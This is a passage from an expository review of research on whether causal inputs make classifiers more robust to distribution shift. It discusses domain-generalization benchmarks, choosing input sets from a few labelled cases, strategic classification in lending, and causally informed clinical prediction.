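That conclusion is consistent with the three real data sets, where many non-causal inputs were stable and many supposed causes were unstable. It also weakens the practical case for sorting inputs by causal role alone. A developer who followed the usual advice and consulted the medical and social literature, as Nastl and Hardt did, would have built the less accurate classifier.

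### Do benchmarks include shifts that break shortcuts?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared standard training with methods designed for new domains, using seven image data sets. It found that standard training, when carefully implemented, was as good as any of those methods.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks cannot show the benefit of avoiding shortcuts, because their test domains don't include shifts that make the shortcuts harmful. As a sign of this problem, they look for "accuracy on the line", a strong positive correlation between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in the new ones across many models.

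For example, suppose one model relies on a feature that is right 75% of the time in every domain, and another relies on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time in training. If the shortcut is still right 80% of the time in the new domain, the second model is more accurate in both domains. If the shortcut is right only 40% of the time there, the second model is less accurate in the new domain. A benchmark with the second kind of shift should therefore not show accuracy on the line. According to the earlier workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable if the non-causal correlations reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

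Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the disease, but only through the doctor's decision to treat it. A classifier that used the tube as a shortcut could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because doctors have not treated them yet.

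Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the benchmarks they examined. These were mainly image data sets, plus a collection of online comments, so the audit does not show that Nastl and Hardt's tabular data sets have the same flaw. But the plots for income, insurance and voting suggest a similar flaw, since many of the non-causal inputs barely shifted.

Average accuracy can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of similar cases on which models with higher accuracy in training did worse (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Such groups sometimes made up over half of the standard test set. Because the method searches for these groups, it shows that failures exist within a good average, but a developer would still need to know in advance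 which cases to worry about.

With enough data, standard training may overcome even a strong shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested this on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, standard training reached 69% accuracy after the shift, compared with 82% for a classifier that saw only grey images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90% and 93%. IRM's accuracy was between the two at both sizes. According to the paper, special methods should help most when the shortcut is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does here, and less when the shifts are subtle and involve many features.

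A benchmark with reversed shortcuts can show whether a method still works after a reversal, but not how often reversals happen. Nastl and Hardt took their tasks from existing collections, so their results are better evidence of how often causal inputs help with ordinary survey and hospital tables. They say advocates of causal methods now need to supply real data sets on which those methods succeed.

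### Choosing inputs with a few labelled cases

A developer may be able to label some cases from the new domain and use them to decide which inputs to trust. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for linear regression. The developer has plenty of labelled data from the old domain, n labelled cases from the new one, and a collection I of candidate input sets. Causal knowledge shortens this collection by ruling out sets whose relation to the label could not have stayed the same between the two domains.

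Their example has two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms. A difference in skin tone between the populations changes the first symptom, and the developer may not know whether the second has changed as well. In the numerical version, the label is the sum of its causes plus noise, and each symptom is the label plus noise. Every noise term has variance 1. The first symptom shifts by t, the second does not shift, and the causes also shift by t, which does no harm here. The mean squared errors in the new population are:

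| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.11 |

The error with all four inputs is 1/3 + t²/9, so using all four is best until t reaches about 1.2 and better than using only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. The graph and the list of shifted variables are enough to identify the stable set. Choosing between that set and all four inputs also requires knowing the size of the shift.

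Kostin and colleagues use the labelled cases to decide:

1. Fit a model for each candidate set on the old domain's data. Fit another model, with all inputs, on half of the labelled cases from the new domain.
2. Reject every candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of the new-domain model. If none remains, use the new-domain model.
3. With the other half of the labelled cases, combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, giving more weight to those that fit better. Reject any candidate that differs too much from this combination, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

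The second step ensures that the old data do little harm. With d inputs, the error of a model trained only on the new domain exceeds the best possible linear error by order d/n, and the procedure's guarantee is never worse than that.

The procedure can do much better if the best candidate stands out. Let Δ be the smallest gap in new-domain error between the best candidate and any other. The procedure does as well as the best candidate if

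Δ ≥ constant × log|I| / n

where |I| is the number of candidate sets. This also requires enough old data, a limited shift in the inputs, at least roughly d log d labelled cases, and a best candidate close to the best linear predictor for the new domain. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases may require a gap of order √(log|I|/n). For a gap of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that means 100 log|I| labelled cases instead of 10 log|I|.

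Kostin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for two candidates that holds even with unlimited old data. If n is less than a constant divided by Δ, no algorithm can reliably get its excess error below Δ/8. An algorithm that must pick one of the two candidates will sometimes pick the worse one. The loss is small in absolute terms, because their errors then differ by at most about 1/n. Whether the factor log|I| is necessary for longer lists is an open question.

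The logarithm also limits how much a graph can reduce the number of labelled cases needed. Narrowing the 16 possible sets of four inputs to two cuts log|I| by a factor of four, so under this bound a developer would need about a quarter as many labelled cases for the same gap. In simulations of the skin-cancer example, the choice of list hardly mattered for small shifts, because the procedure kept all inputs with every list. It also hardly mattered for large shifts, because even four labelled cases were enough to reject the unstable sets. Causal knowledge helped most at medium shifts, where longer lists led to larger errors with four labelled cases. With eight cases, the differences were much smaller.

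Sometimes full causal knowledge does not shorten the list of input sets to consider. If every input is an effect of the label and any of their mechanisms may change, any non-empty group of inputs could be the one that stays stable. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in this case, a list guaranteed to contain the best set for every possible new domain must include every subset.

The procedure was tested on three sets of real measurements, two of them from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a controllable lamp, polarising filters and sensors. The first light-tunnel task was to predict a sensor reading after an intervention absent from the training data. The candidates were the input sets that had passed a test of invariance across three training domains. A model trained on the pooled training data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The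 new procedure had a low error with few labelled cases, and did better than simple selection as the number of labelled cases grew.

The second test predicted the lamp's brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. The candidates were 21 models trained on different combinations of domains and objectives. The procedure was the only method that successfully moved from the best candidate to the new-domain model as labels accumulated. Simple selection sometimes did worse than ignoring the old data.

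The third test predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. No input set passed the invariance test, so the team used all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates. The third test therefore used no causal knowledge and cannot show how much such knowledge helps. In all three tests, the team set the procedure's thresholds by a rule of thumb that does not guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

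### When people respond to the classifier

Causal inputs have a clearer advantage when people change their data to get a favourable decision. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, but education may be correlated with repayment only because both depend on family background, which the bank does not observe.

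Suppose an applicant repays if monthly income plus help from relatives is at least $5,000, and relatives provide either nothing or $2,000. The bank doesn't know who gets help, so it can't tell which applicants with incomes between $3,000 and $5,000 will repay. Now suppose the bank requires an income of $5,000, and every applicant is willing and able to earn up to $2,000 more to get the loan. All the applicants in that range raise their incomes to $5,000, receive the loan and repay it. Those who still fall short would not have repaid, so the bank makes no mistakes.

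If the bank also counts education in an applicant's favor, some applicants may get a cheap certificate instead of increasing their income. They would receive the loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier using only causes can avoid all errors in this way if three main conditions hold. The recorded causes and the hidden one must fully determine the outcome, improving the causes must never make the outcome worse, and people must be willing to make enough effort. For example, if applicants could add only $1,000 to their incomes, the bank would wrongly reject those who have help from relatives and incomes between $3,000 and $4,000.

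A weaker guarantee covers outcomes that are partly random. It limits cross-entropy, a measure of error that grows without bound as a classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. After people adapt, the cross-entropy of the best causes-only classifier cannot exceed the uncertainty about the hidden cause plus the remaining uncertainty about the label. The best classifier with all inputs has no such limit. But the limit can be loose. When the hidden cause and label are both yes-or-no, it can be as high as two bits, while assigning everyone a probability of 50% gives an error of only one bit.

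In simulations, the team searched for the linear classifier with the fewest errors after people had adapted. When people could make only small changes, the best classifier still used the non-causal input. The weight on that input shrank as people became able to make larger changes, and eventually reached zero. When people made more effort in testing than the developer had planned for, the causes-only classifier kept its accuracy, but the classifier with both inputs did not.

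Applicants may lose from such a policy in the short term, because the bank approves fewer of them. They can still benefit overall if an undeserved approval is harmful enough, as when a borrower defaults and loses a home. The main evidence comes from simulated data, and a supplementary test with real values for the observed input gave similar results. The theory also assumes that people know how the classifier works and respond with the least effort.

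In this setting, people have a reason to manipulate the non-causal input, whereas in most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks they have no obvious reason to alter their answers to suit a classifier. The setting also differs from the earlier insurance example, where safe effects of the label could remain as inputs.

### Clinical prediction

Causal inputs did not improve accuracy in any of the seven tasks, out of Nastl and Hardt's 16, that concerned health conditions or hospital outcomes, although hospitals seem a promising place for them because equipment, treatment and record-keeping vary so much from one hospital to another. Nastl and Hardt suggest two other medical tasks on which causal methods might succeed: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system.

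Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, report more favourable results. They used intensive-care records from about 187,000 patients to predict six outcomes over the next 24 hours, including kidney injury, sepsis and death. Their method, cDEEP, selected 17 to 27 of the 39 inputs for each outcome. They trained it on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on patients aged 76 or older.

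With only the selected inputs, cDEEP matched or beat IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and another general method in most comparisons, although those methods used all 39 inputs. cDEEP also differs from them in other ways, so this result does not isolate the value of the selected inputs. For a fairer comparison, the team fine-tuned a version of cDEEP on all 39 inputs, and it did better than the version with only the selected inputs. The results were similar when the team trained on patients admitted before 2014 and tested on later ones.

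The selected inputs may not be causes either. Cheng and colleagues use a form of Granger causality that counts an input as a cause if changing it alters the network's prediction. An early effect of a disease can easily pass this test. For kidney injury, the method selected creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail and which doctors use to diagnose the condition. Creatinine is a child of kidney injury, so a classifier restricted to true parents could not use it.
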